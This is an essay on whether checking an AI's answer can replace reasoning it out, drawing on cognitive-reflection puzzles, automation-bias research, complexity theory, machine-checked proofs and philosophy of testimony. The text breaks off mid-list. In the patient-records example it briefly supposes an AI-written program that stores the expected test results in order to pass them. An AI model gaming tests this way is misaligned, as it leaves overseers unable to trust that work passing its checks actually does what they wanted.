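# Reviewing versus reasoning: can checking an AI's answer replace working out the judgement yourself?

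## What reviewing and reasoning each involve

In human review of AI output, a person approves, corrects or rejects an AI system's finished answer. For example, a programmer might read suggested code before adding it to a product, or a doctor might look over a proposed diagnosis. The practice rests on the assumption, seldom stated, that someone who judges an answer well enough does not also have to work it out. Engineers and psychologists were testing versions of that assumption long before chatbots, mostly in control rooms and flight simulators. Whether it holds depends a good deal on the kind of problem, and at least as much on what people wanted the judgement for.

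### The bat and the ball

A short arithmetic problem shows the difference between reviewing and reasoning. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, used it to test whether people stop to think. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Solving it means finding the ball's price, x. The bat costs x + $1.00, so together they cost 2x + $1.00. That total is $1.10, so 2x = $0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

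Most people say the ball costs 10 cents. A one-line check shows that this is wrong. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat, which costs $1 more, costs $1.10, and the pair costs $1.20 instead of $1.10. The check doesn't require algebra or knowing the right answer first.

Suppose an AI assistant gives this explanation: the two items cost $1.10, the bat accounts for $1.00 of that, this leaves $0.10 for the ball, and, as a check, $1.00 plus $0.10 makes $1.10. The arithmetic is right, but the second step treats "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00", and the final check tests only the total, not the difference. The explanation is fluent, meaning that people can read and follow it easily, whether or not it is true. Someone who asks only whether each line follows smoothly from the last will accept the whole explanation. To catch the error, the reader has to go back to the question and test 10 cents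 against both of its conditions.

In 2005, Frederick believed that catching the error in the bat-and-ball problem amounted to solving it, because nearly everyone who avoided answering 10 cents went on to answer 5 cents. A long series of experiments he published with Andrew Meyer in 2023, quoted at length in the blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), suggests he was too optimistic. They point out that almost anybody can subtract $0.10 from $1.00, so the high error rate means that people either skip the check or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Warnings to be careful helped little, raising the share of correct answers from 13% to 23% in one comparison. A printed hint that 10 cents was wrong helped more, adding 17 to 23 percentage points when one group saw it and another did not. Many people who saw the hint still failed because they could not or would not find the right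 answer, even though they knew which one to reject.

The strangest result comes from a version of the bat-and-ball problem with prices of $110 and $100, in which the ball costs $5. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reproduces the wording. When the experimenters asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5, only 31% gave that answer. When they told people the answer was $5 and asked them to type it, 77% did. Some of the others may have been joking or not reading. The blogger, an economist, would have liked to see a version that paid for right answers, but doubts that this explains the result. Either way, the result is evidence against the idea that having a correct answer on the page is enough.

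Meyer and Frederick suspect that people do check their answers, but only roughly, and accept any answer that is close to right. When they narrowed the price gap between bat and ball, which moves the intuitive answer further from the correct one, people slowed down and the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 57%. A reviewer who checks this way will reject absurd answers but accept ones that are only slightly wrong. The participants were mostly dealing with answers they had thought of themselves, though researchers have since also shown people an AI's wrong answers to such puzzles.

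### Starting from an answer and starting from the evidence

Reviewing means deciding whether to accept, correct or reject an answer that someone or something else has produced. Independent reasoning means working from the evidence to a conclusion before seeing another's answer.

| | Reviewing | Independent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | The question, a candidate answer, often an explanation, and whatever evidence the reviewer goes and looks at | The question and the evidence |
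| Work to do | Test the candidate and decide whether it passes | Frame the question, search for possible answers, weigh them, decide when to stop |
| Yields | A verdict, sometimes with a correction | A conclusion, the route to it, and some knowledge of what failed along the way |

The middle row is easy to overlook in the bat-and-ball problem because the puzzle's author had already framed the question. Ordinary questions are less well framed. Suppose a manager asks an AI why sales fell in March, and the AI attributes the fall to a price rise. A reviewer can confirm that the price went up and that sales then went down. A person starting from the figures has to work out whether March was unusual compared with earlier years, what else changed that month, and how many explanations to try before writing one down. The reviewer can ask these questions too, but the AI's answer doesn't mention them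 and looks complete without them.

A ready answer affects people even when they thought of it themselves. Frederick found that people did far better on a problem of the same form in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. No number comes to mind immediately for that problem, so people have to compute the answer. An AI that answers both problems gives the reader a ready number each time, which may remove some of the protection that the awkward figures gave.

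Good reviewing borrows steps from reasoning. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), which develops a questionnaire on the subject, verification includes pausing before endorsing an output, checking outside sources, looking for other interpretations and for evidence against the answer, and being willing to reopen the conclusion later. Someone who did all that thoroughly would have reasoned the matter through, but they would still be reviewing by the definition above, because the answer came first. The order would make no practical difference if people could set aside what they had read, but whether it does make a difference is an empirical question.

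*Agentivism* (2026), a theory of how people learn with AI, goes further and treats checking as part of the thinking. According to the theory, learners who compare alternatives or justify accepting a suggestion stay engaged with the task, while those who don't can mistake fluent output for their own understanding. That seems right for this demanding kind of review, but it doesn't support glancing at an answer and clicking "accept", which in practice is also called reviewing.

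### Four things people want from a judgement

The question whether review can replace reasoning has no single answer, partly because people want different things from a judgement:

1. a correct answer;
2. well-founded confidence, meaning grounds for belief that would have looked different if the answer had been wrong;
3. an understanding of the reasons;
4. someone who can answer for it, whom others can question and hold responsible.

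Suppose the AI says the ball costs 5 cents. Anyone who accepts this has a correct answer, whether or not they check it. A reviewer who checks it against both conditions also has good reason to be fully confident in it, because $0.05 and $1.05 add up to $1.10 and differ by $1.00, and no other pair of prices does both. For this purpose, the reviewer is no worse off than the person who did the algebra.

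Checking the answer does not show the reviewer why the leftover 10 cents has to be halved. In the banana and bagel problem, the solver can use the same method again, subtracting 13 from 37 and halving the remaining 24 to get 12 cents. A reviewer who has only confirmed the first answer has no method to reuse and may have to wait for another answer to check.

People are often confident without good reason, and this probably feels much the same to them as well-founded confidence. Frederick asked people what share of others would solve the bat-and-ball problem. Those who had wrongly answered 10 cents guessed 92%, while those who had correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62%. The people who got it wrong thought the problem was easier, which is a little different from being surer of their own answer.

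A signature shows who is responsible for a judgement, but that person may not be able to explain it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who submitted a court brief without knowing that an AI had invented six of its case citations. The court could question the lawyers, but they could hardly have explained why those cases supported their argument.

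Independent reasoning does not guarantee the four either. A person who works alone and arrives at 10 cents has a wrong answer, misplaced confidence and a mistaken account of the reasons, and can at most take responsibility for the error. Not everyone needs all four, though. A traveller who asks when the last train leaves needs the right time, not the reasons behind the timetable. Deference means adopting a conclusion because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons oneself. It serves the traveller well if the source is good. A student who defers on homework gets the answer but misses the practice in reasoning that the homework was meant to provide.

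### Names for the errors

Research on automation has a settled vocabulary for what goes wrong between people and the systems that advise them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong | A programmer accepts suggested code that contains a security hole |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting an AI's answer when it is right | A doctor overrules a correct diagnosis because last week's was wrong |
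| Automation complacency | Monitoring a usually reliable system less closely than its possible failures call for | An operator stops looking at the gauges because the alarm has worked all year |
| Automation bias | Letting an automated answer replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence | A recruiter reads the software's ranking and leaves the applications unopened |
| Omission error | Missing a problem the system did not flag | A pharmacist overlooks a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared |
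| Commission error | Acting on wrong advice the system gave | A pilot shuts down a healthy engine on a false warning, with normal readings in view |

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance and under-reliance, which are things people do, from trust, which is a state of mind. A hurried reviewer may thoroughly distrust a system and still approve its answer. The researchers also point out that reliance is hard to measure. If someone would have answered 10 cents unaided and then accepts an AI's answer of 10 cents, this counts as over-reliance even though the AI may have changed nothing. Some experimenters therefore record people's first answers and count how often they switch. Another useful measure is the catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the reviewer ends up with the right one, so changing 10 cents to 20, which is also wrong, does not count as a catch.

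Complacency concerns how closely people watch an automated system, and automation bias concerns how they use the evidence. Researchers mostly studied the two separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed both and proposed a single model. It found that complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

In an experiment for NASA, reported in *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students carry out simulated flight tasks. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave wrong directions on another 6. Its users knew that it was fallible and that their gauges and other instruments were always accurate. They still made errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the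 aid. They also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong directions even though the same screen showed better evidence.

The aided group still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against about 84 for the unaided group. The help the aid gave when it was right outweighed the errors it caused. An organisation that cared only about the total would therefore be right to install it, but one that feared a particular rare event would need to check whether the aid tended to miss that event.

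### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic statement of the worry about leaving people to check machines. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. They automate what they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are monitoring the system to see that it works correctly and, when it does not, stepping in or calling someone who can.

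Automation prepares people badly for taking over, because their skills fade with disuse and they need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. By then they had already made predictions and decisions they could use in making the next one. Someone who has only watched the process has to act without most of this, usually when something has gone wrong. A person reviewing an AI's report has a milder version of the same problem, because they have the conclusion but not the failed attempts that would show where it is weak.

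Bainbridge thought monitoring a computer's decisions was a worse job than making them, though it looks easier. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more into account, so the operator cannot check each step as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But the computer may be there because human judgement was not good enough, so if the two disagree, it is unclear whose decision should stand. She called this an "impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her related point that monitors without skill in the work would not know what they were looking at or looking for.

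Bainbridge considers a remedy: if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should reach them by methods, and at a speed, that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Having people do the whole job alongside the machine can make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which this happened because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

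How much of this applies to a written answer is debatable. Operators must respond to a chemical process as it runs, but a reviewer can spend hours on a report, so the part of her argument that depends on speed is much weaker here. More time may not be enough, however. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), on research done with AI, argues that long, interconnected outputs can demand more attention and expertise, as well as more time, than a reviewer has, and that even experienced researchers lose track of which statements came from evidence and which began as the AI's suggestions.

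The bat-and-ball problem shows a different limit to Bainbridge's argument. A person can refute "10 cents" without knowing how the machine arrived at it, by checking it against the conditions in the question. Her objection is strongest when the only way to tell a good answer from a bad one is to go through the reasoning again.

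## When an answer is easier to check than to find

In problems like the bat and the ball, testing an answer takes less work than finding one. Computer scientists measure this difference precisely by counting the steps a computer needs for each task and looking at how fast each count grows as the problem gets bigger.

### Subset sums and the class NP

Do some of the ten numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79, 85, 92 and 103 add up to exactly 250? This is a small example of the subset-sum problem. The slow way to solve it is to try every selection. Each number is either in or out, which makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, selections. But if someone suggests 23, 58, 66 and 103, you only have to add them up to see that the answer is yes.

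A list of 100 numbers has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible selections, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But checking one suggested selection takes at most 99 additions. Cleverer methods avoid much of the search, especially when the numbers are small, but nobody has found one that stays fast on every list as the lists get longer and the numbers get bigger.

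The suggested selection is a certificate, meaning a short piece of evidence that lets someone confirm a "yes" without repeating the search. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size n, such as n² or n³. Trying every selection takes a number of steps that grows much faster, because the work doubles with each number added to the list.

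P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. The P versus NP problem is whether every question whose "yes" answers are quick to check is also quick to answer. Most computer scientists expect that the answer is no, but the problem remains open. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. This means that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about whether a set of short logical conditions can all hold at once, needs less search than researchers had assumed.

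The definition of NP guarantees a quick check only for "yes" answers. Suppose an AI reports that no selection of numbers from a list adds up to the target. The reviewer then has no selection to check. Sometimes there is a shortcut, such as when every number on the list is even and the target is odd, so no selection can reach it. Without one, the reviewer must either search again or trust that the AI searched properly. Many claims people ask an AI to confirm have this form, for instance that a contract contains no damaging clause or that a program has no security hole. A reviewer can inspect a reported hole, but has no particular place to look when the AI reports that there are none.

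### Wentworth and Christiano on checking in general

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that whether an answer is easier to check than to find depends on the problem, though people often take P versus NP to show that checking is easier in general. NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of these problems are hard to solve, but we can't infer anything from this about problems without easy checks. Everyday experience is probably misleading in the same way, because people tend to delegate work whose results they can judge.

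Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually finish instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, since a single instruction to print "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the writer has to produce only one program while the checker has to handle all of them. Anyone can see that the "hello" program halts. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a practical version of this point. Suppose someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. They can reject it and ask for another without settling whether it halts.

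Multiplication shows how much easier a claim can be to check when the requester also asks for evidence. Someone who multiplies the primes 89 and 97 gets 8,633 and knows that it is a product of exactly two primes. A reviewer who receives only the number 8,633 and tries the primes in order will find a divisor on the 24th attempt, and the same search becomes impractical for numbers hundreds of digits long. If the reviewer also receives the two factors, which serve as a certificate for the claim, they only need to multiply them and check that each is prime.

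Christiano also thought that the intuition that checking is easier than finding came more from ordinary life than from complexity theory. His examples were that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answered that reviewing papers looks easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. He suggested that if missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that a fair chance of catching a problem is usually enough to make delegation work.

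Their hardest case was software security. Because an attacker can hide a flaw anywhere in a program, a reviewer has to check all of it, so Christiano accepted that certifying an arbitrary program as secure is much harder than writing a secure one. He hoped that other AI systems could look for the flaws, since people can usually confirm a flaw once someone points it out. Wentworth replied that if there were flaws people could not recognise even with help, people would mostly not know about them, so the lack of known examples proves little. Christiano thought researchers could get better evidence by looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. In software, they could settle disputes by having someone carry out the attack. He had looked at entries from a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code and found that laypeople could see the trick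 fairly quickly once someone showed them.

Others in the wider debate added that only the producer gets to choose the methods. A careful programmer can keep to techniques she understands and avoid error-prone ones, while someone reviewing a stranger's code has to deal with whatever the stranger used. Websites that let users post formatted text face this problem. It is hard to be sure that arbitrary HTML, the code behind web pages, is harmless, so many sites accept only a simpler format that cannot do much damage.

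The website example fits the objection, but it also supports Christiano, because the site made checking easier by limiting what it would accept. Wentworth is right that answers are not always easy to check, and this matters most when the request is to confirm that nothing is wrong. Christiano is also right that people who commission work can often demand it in a form they can check, but his policy relies on reviewers noticing when they have failed to check something. They will send back an argument they cannot follow, but are less likely to send back the explanation that put the ball at 10 cents, which was easy to follow and even ended with a check.

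### Cheap checks and prepared checks

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is more optimistic. Wei, an AI researcher, starts from tasks that are much easier to verify than to do, such as sudoku puzzles and research questions whose answers take hundreds of web pages to find but only a few to confirm. He acknowledges that other tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

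The 900-digit sum does have a quick partial check. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine, so a reviewer can compare remainders without doing the full addition. This catches roughly eight out of nine random errors. It never catches two swapped digits, because swapping digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. The check's usefulness therefore depends on which mistakes the producer tends to make.

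Wei's example of a website needs the same qualification. He writes that building something like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but that any layperson can quickly verify that it works. That is true of the parts a layperson can see, but uploading a photo and watching it appear doesn't show whether the site stores passwords safely.

Wei also makes an observation that is more useful for reviewers: people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and a programmer with a good set of tests can judge a new solution in seconds without reading the code. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, which may take as much thought as solving the problem, but reviewers can then use them to check any number of answers.

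Wei is mainly interested in training AI, which goes faster when a computer can grade many attempts quickly and reliably. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If he is right, AI will tend to be strongest at tasks that are easy to check, and the answers that most need a careful human reviewer will tend to be hard to check.

### A certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis

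Long mathematical proofs used to take a lot of work to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were "99%" sure, as Xataka recounts in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*. Hales decided that only a machine could settle whether the proof was correct.

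He wanted a formal proof, one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). People had to translate the argument into that form by hand, which took about 20 work-years. AI can now do the translating. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

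Lean, the most popular proof-checking system among mathematicians, has a large outer part that expands what people or AI systems write into very simple steps. A small inner part, the kernel, checks each step against the rules. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set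 out a week earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same proof file |
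| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they match |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several checkers, written separately and in different programming languages, accepted it |

Bugs were a reasonable worry because a recent bug in Lean had affected the soundness of its checking. Using several checkers helps because separately written programs are unlikely to share a mistake, as Hindustan Times points out in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. One of the others checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

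A few days later Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the new proof proves exactly the same statements and that six kernels accepted it. The statements and the checkers were already in place and worked like one of Wei's answer keys, so nobody needed to compare the new argument with the old one line by line.

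This is probably the best case for review. Anyone who relies on the result has well-founded confidence, in the sense used earlier, because the kernel would have rejected a proof with a false step. It also fits Christiano's advice. Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no referee could have read, and he released the argument in a form that a computer could check instead.

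On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Masullo had shared the work with other mathematicians months before, and that they were still working through it after the Lean community had certified the far longer proof Alpöge announced.

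### What people still had to check

Computers checked the steps, but people had to make sure that the formal statement meant what it was supposed to mean. Buzzard shows how this can go wrong with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. Lean accepts the two-line version as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

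That slip would be discovered, because a false statement has no valid proof. It would be more dangerous if the formal version were true but much easier to prove than the real theorem. Every step of the proof could then be correct, the kernel would accept it, and a reader who saw only the word "verified" couldn't tell that it proved the wrong statement.

The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement fits on one line, although it relies on definitions elsewhere in Mathlib, and Alpöge did not write it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

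Other theorems have formal statements that are harder to check. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, also has a machine-checked proof, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate ones carefully. He also found that around 38 of 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily have assumed so.

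Certification also did not explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was offering a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Rubinstein began writing a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. By 22 November the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright, although the Lean code had already established the theorem.

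Longer guides soon followed, one of 1,687 pages and another of 1,155. AI did much of the writing, and by the start of December nobody had completed an independent human review of them, according to Root.cz in *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. So mathematicians were surer of the proof than of the explanations of it. A mistake in a guide would not cast doubt on the theorem, but it could mislead someone learning from it.

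### A counterexample that one person can check

The Jacobian conjecture suggests that length is only part of what keeps people from understanding the Riemann proof. The conjecture's counterexample fits in three lines, and a patient person can check it by hand.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is locally reversible, meaning that different inputs that are close together give different outputs. The conjecture was that any polynomial map that is locally reversible everywhere must be reversible as a whole.

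In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. It turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking the counterexample means confirming that the determinant equals −2 everywhere, which takes some routine algebra, and that different inputs can give the same output. The input (0, 0, −1/4) makes nearly every term zero and gives (−1/4, 0, 0). The inputs (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) give the same result; for the first of these, for example, the third number of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Since three inputs share one output, the output doesn't determine the input, and the conjecture is false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also confirmed the counterexample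 with another proof-checking system, Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

The mathematician Terence Tao agreed that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, but wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) because, presented as a bare formula, it "appears like a massive miracle". For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to cancel to zero, while a general polynomial of this kind has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Checking the formula confirms that the coefficients cancel but doesn't explain why.

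Tao rebuilt the example from something familiar, multiplying polynomials. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which root goes with the linear factor. A map that takes each such pair to its product therefore gives the same output for three different inputs, so it is not reversible as a whole.

Multiplying the two factors is still reversible locally, provided the linear factor's root differs from both of the quadratic's roots. If the factors change slightly, the roots move only slightly, so anyone who sees the new cubic can tell which root belonged to the linear factor. An extra condition keeps that root distinct from the other two and fixes how to split any constant multiplier between the factors.

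This version of the map is defined on a larger space than the one in the conjecture, so Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of it. With a well-chosen slice, a change of variables turns the inputs into ordinary three-dimensional space. In the new variables, the map is essentially the formula above.

Tao says he can verify by calculation that the slice works, but has no fully satisfying geometric reason why it does. Still, a reader of his account knows where the three inputs come from and which step remains unexplained, and could try the same construction on another problem. Someone who had only checked the formula, like the reviewer who confirmed that the ball costs 5 cents, would have no method to use on the next problem.

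### When tests stand in for what people wanted

Mathematicians could certify the Riemann proof so quickly partly because they already agreed on what the hypothesis says. People rarely state everyday requests that exactly.

Suppose a clinic asks an AI to write a program that merges duplicate patient records, and gives it twenty test cases. The AI's program merges any two records with the same name and date of birth, and it passes all twenty tests. A month later, the program merges the records of two women named Maria Garcia who were born on the same day. The clinic would call this a mistake, but it had never written down what counts as a duplicate and had relied on the tests instead.

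A programmer who wrote the program from scratch would have had to choose a rule, and might have stopped to ask about people who share a name. The reviewer sees twenty passed tests and has no particular reason to ask. More tests would help only with situations somebody has already thought of. Tests are even weaker evidence if the producer can see them. In the extreme case, a program could store the twenty expected results and return them, and the clinic would learn nothing about how it would handle the next patient.

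The clinic could instead write a complete specification and demand a formal proof that the program meets it. That may well be worth doing for critical software. For most programs, though, writing down exactly what people want takes at least as much work as writing the code, and someone still has to check that the specification is right. Even Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's theorem was faulty, and a specification for medical records would be much longer.

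For some requests, nobody could write the specification. Suppose a shopper wants to know which fridge is best for her, given what she will care about in the long run. An AI could give her a flawless proof that one model is best, and she still couldn't tell whether the proof started from the right assumptions about her, because she doesn't know her own preferences that precisely. She can check the price and whether the fridge fits in the kitchen. These checks rule out some wrong fridges, but several bad choices might pass.

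Checking a policy memo presents the same difficulty. Suppose an AI recommends that a city make its buses free. A reviewer can look up the passenger figures, follow the citations and redo the budget arithmetic, and any of these checks might reveal a serious error. If the memo passes them all, the recommendation may still be poor, because it also depends on the city having no better use for the money, such as running more buses or cutting fares only for people on low incomes. Like the claim that no selection of numbers reaches a target, this claim has no certificate. There is also no complete list of options to search, and councillors may disagree about what would make one option better than another. Trying the policy may not settle the question either. If the city makes buses free and more people ride them, it still won't know how many would have done so had it spent the money on more frequent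 services.

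## What accepting a conclusion leaves out

Suppose the AI correctly advises the councillors to make the buses free, and they accept the advice because the AI has been right about transport before. They may even know that the policy is right. But they can't explain why free buses are better than more frequent ones, so if the budget shrinks next year, they will have to ask the AI again.

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from understanding why it is so. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, discusses someone who knows that faulty wiring burned down a house but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Hazlett thinks it is as natural to say that this person understands why the house burned down without knowing why as it is to say that they know why without understanding why, so the words alone don't settle much. It is easier to agree that this person couldn't look at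 the wiring in another house and tell whether it was dangerous.

### Hills's six abilities

In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Alison Hills defines understanding by abilities of this kind. She writes about morality, but her definition fits other subjects too. To understand why a conclusion is true, a person must believe it, believe the correct reasons for it, and be able to do six things with them.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) includes a dilemma in which a woman agrees to sell her old laptop to her uncle for $200, then discovers that she could get $300 for it online. Suppose an AI advises her to sell it to her uncle, because she gave him her word and he is counting on it. She reads the argument, finds nothing wrong with it and approves it.

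| Ability | What it takes in the laptop case |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See how the promise bears on the choice when the AI explains it |
| Explain it in one's own words | Tell the online buyer why the laptop is no longer for sale, without the AI's text |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Hear about the promise and the two offers, and conclude that the uncle should have it |
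| Draw the right conclusion in a similar case | Decide who gets the laptop if she promised it to a stranger for $200 and her uncle then offers $300 |
| Give the reasons for the conclusion | Hear only that the uncle should have it, and name the promise |
| Give the reasons in a similar case | Hear that she may take the $300 if her uncle lets her off, and explain that the promise no longer binds her |

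Approving the argument uses the first ability. If she checks whether the promise supports the advice, she arguably uses the third as well, although she already has the conclusion. She may have the other four, but she can approve the argument without using them.

In the changed case, the uncle and the stranger swap places. If the promise is what counts, the stranger should now get the laptop. But suppose the seller concluded from the AI's explanation that family matters more than money. She will sell to her uncle and break her word to the stranger. She would have approved the original advice just as readily, so her approval would not have revealed the mistake. She could also have made this mistake working alone, since people sometimes reach the right answer for a bad reason.

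### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Hills uses this account to explain a puzzle about moral testimony, being told that something is right or wrong. Most people would happily take a friend's word that animals can suffer. It seems odder to ask the friend whether eating meat is wrong, hear "yes" and leave it at that. Yet if the friend is reliable, this looks like an easy way to gain knowledge, so it is unclear what would be wrong with it.

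Part of Hills's answer is that someone with moral understanding can judge new cases, as in the laptop example. She also thinks people deserve full moral credit only when they do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who means well but gives correct change only because someone said it was right. She thinks this shopkeeper does the right thing, but the action lacks moral worth because it isn't based on the reasons that make it right.

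Some philosophers doubt that anything is wrong with taking moral testimony. Paulina Sliwa argues that the standard examples seem odd for other reasons. The person taking the testimony may be ignorant of something basic, trying to avoid responsibility, or asking about a question so disputed that no adviser is reliable. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising the subtler kinds. Jones thinks Peter should believe the women he knows when they call a man sexist and he can't see why.

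Peter's case is hard for Hills because he would judge worse if he insisted on thinking for himself. The blog post *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) makes the general objection that although testimony may give people less than understanding, they wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring it. Hills largely accepts this. She compares people with poor moral judgement to people who can't stop at one glass of wine the way a temperate person would. Some people with poor judgement should practise, but others will fail and had better do as someone wiser says. She concludes that relying on moral testimony is usually less than ideal, but not always unacceptable.

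Hills's argument therefore counts more against simple deference than against review. She doesn't object to taking advice and assessing it critically. The woman with the laptop did assess the AI's reasons, if only briefly, and she can use the abilities Hills describes to check how well she understood them.

### A proof nobody can read through

Mathematicians had a similar argument about a computer proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem says that four colours are enough for any map, if regions that share a border must have different colours. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) explains the strategy that Alfred Kempe introduced in 1879:

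1. Assume that some map needs a fifth colour, and take the smallest such map.
2. List arrangements of regions such that every map must contain at least one of them.
3. Show that, whichever arrangement the map contains, one could remove it, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the arrangement back and adjust the colours without needing a fifth.
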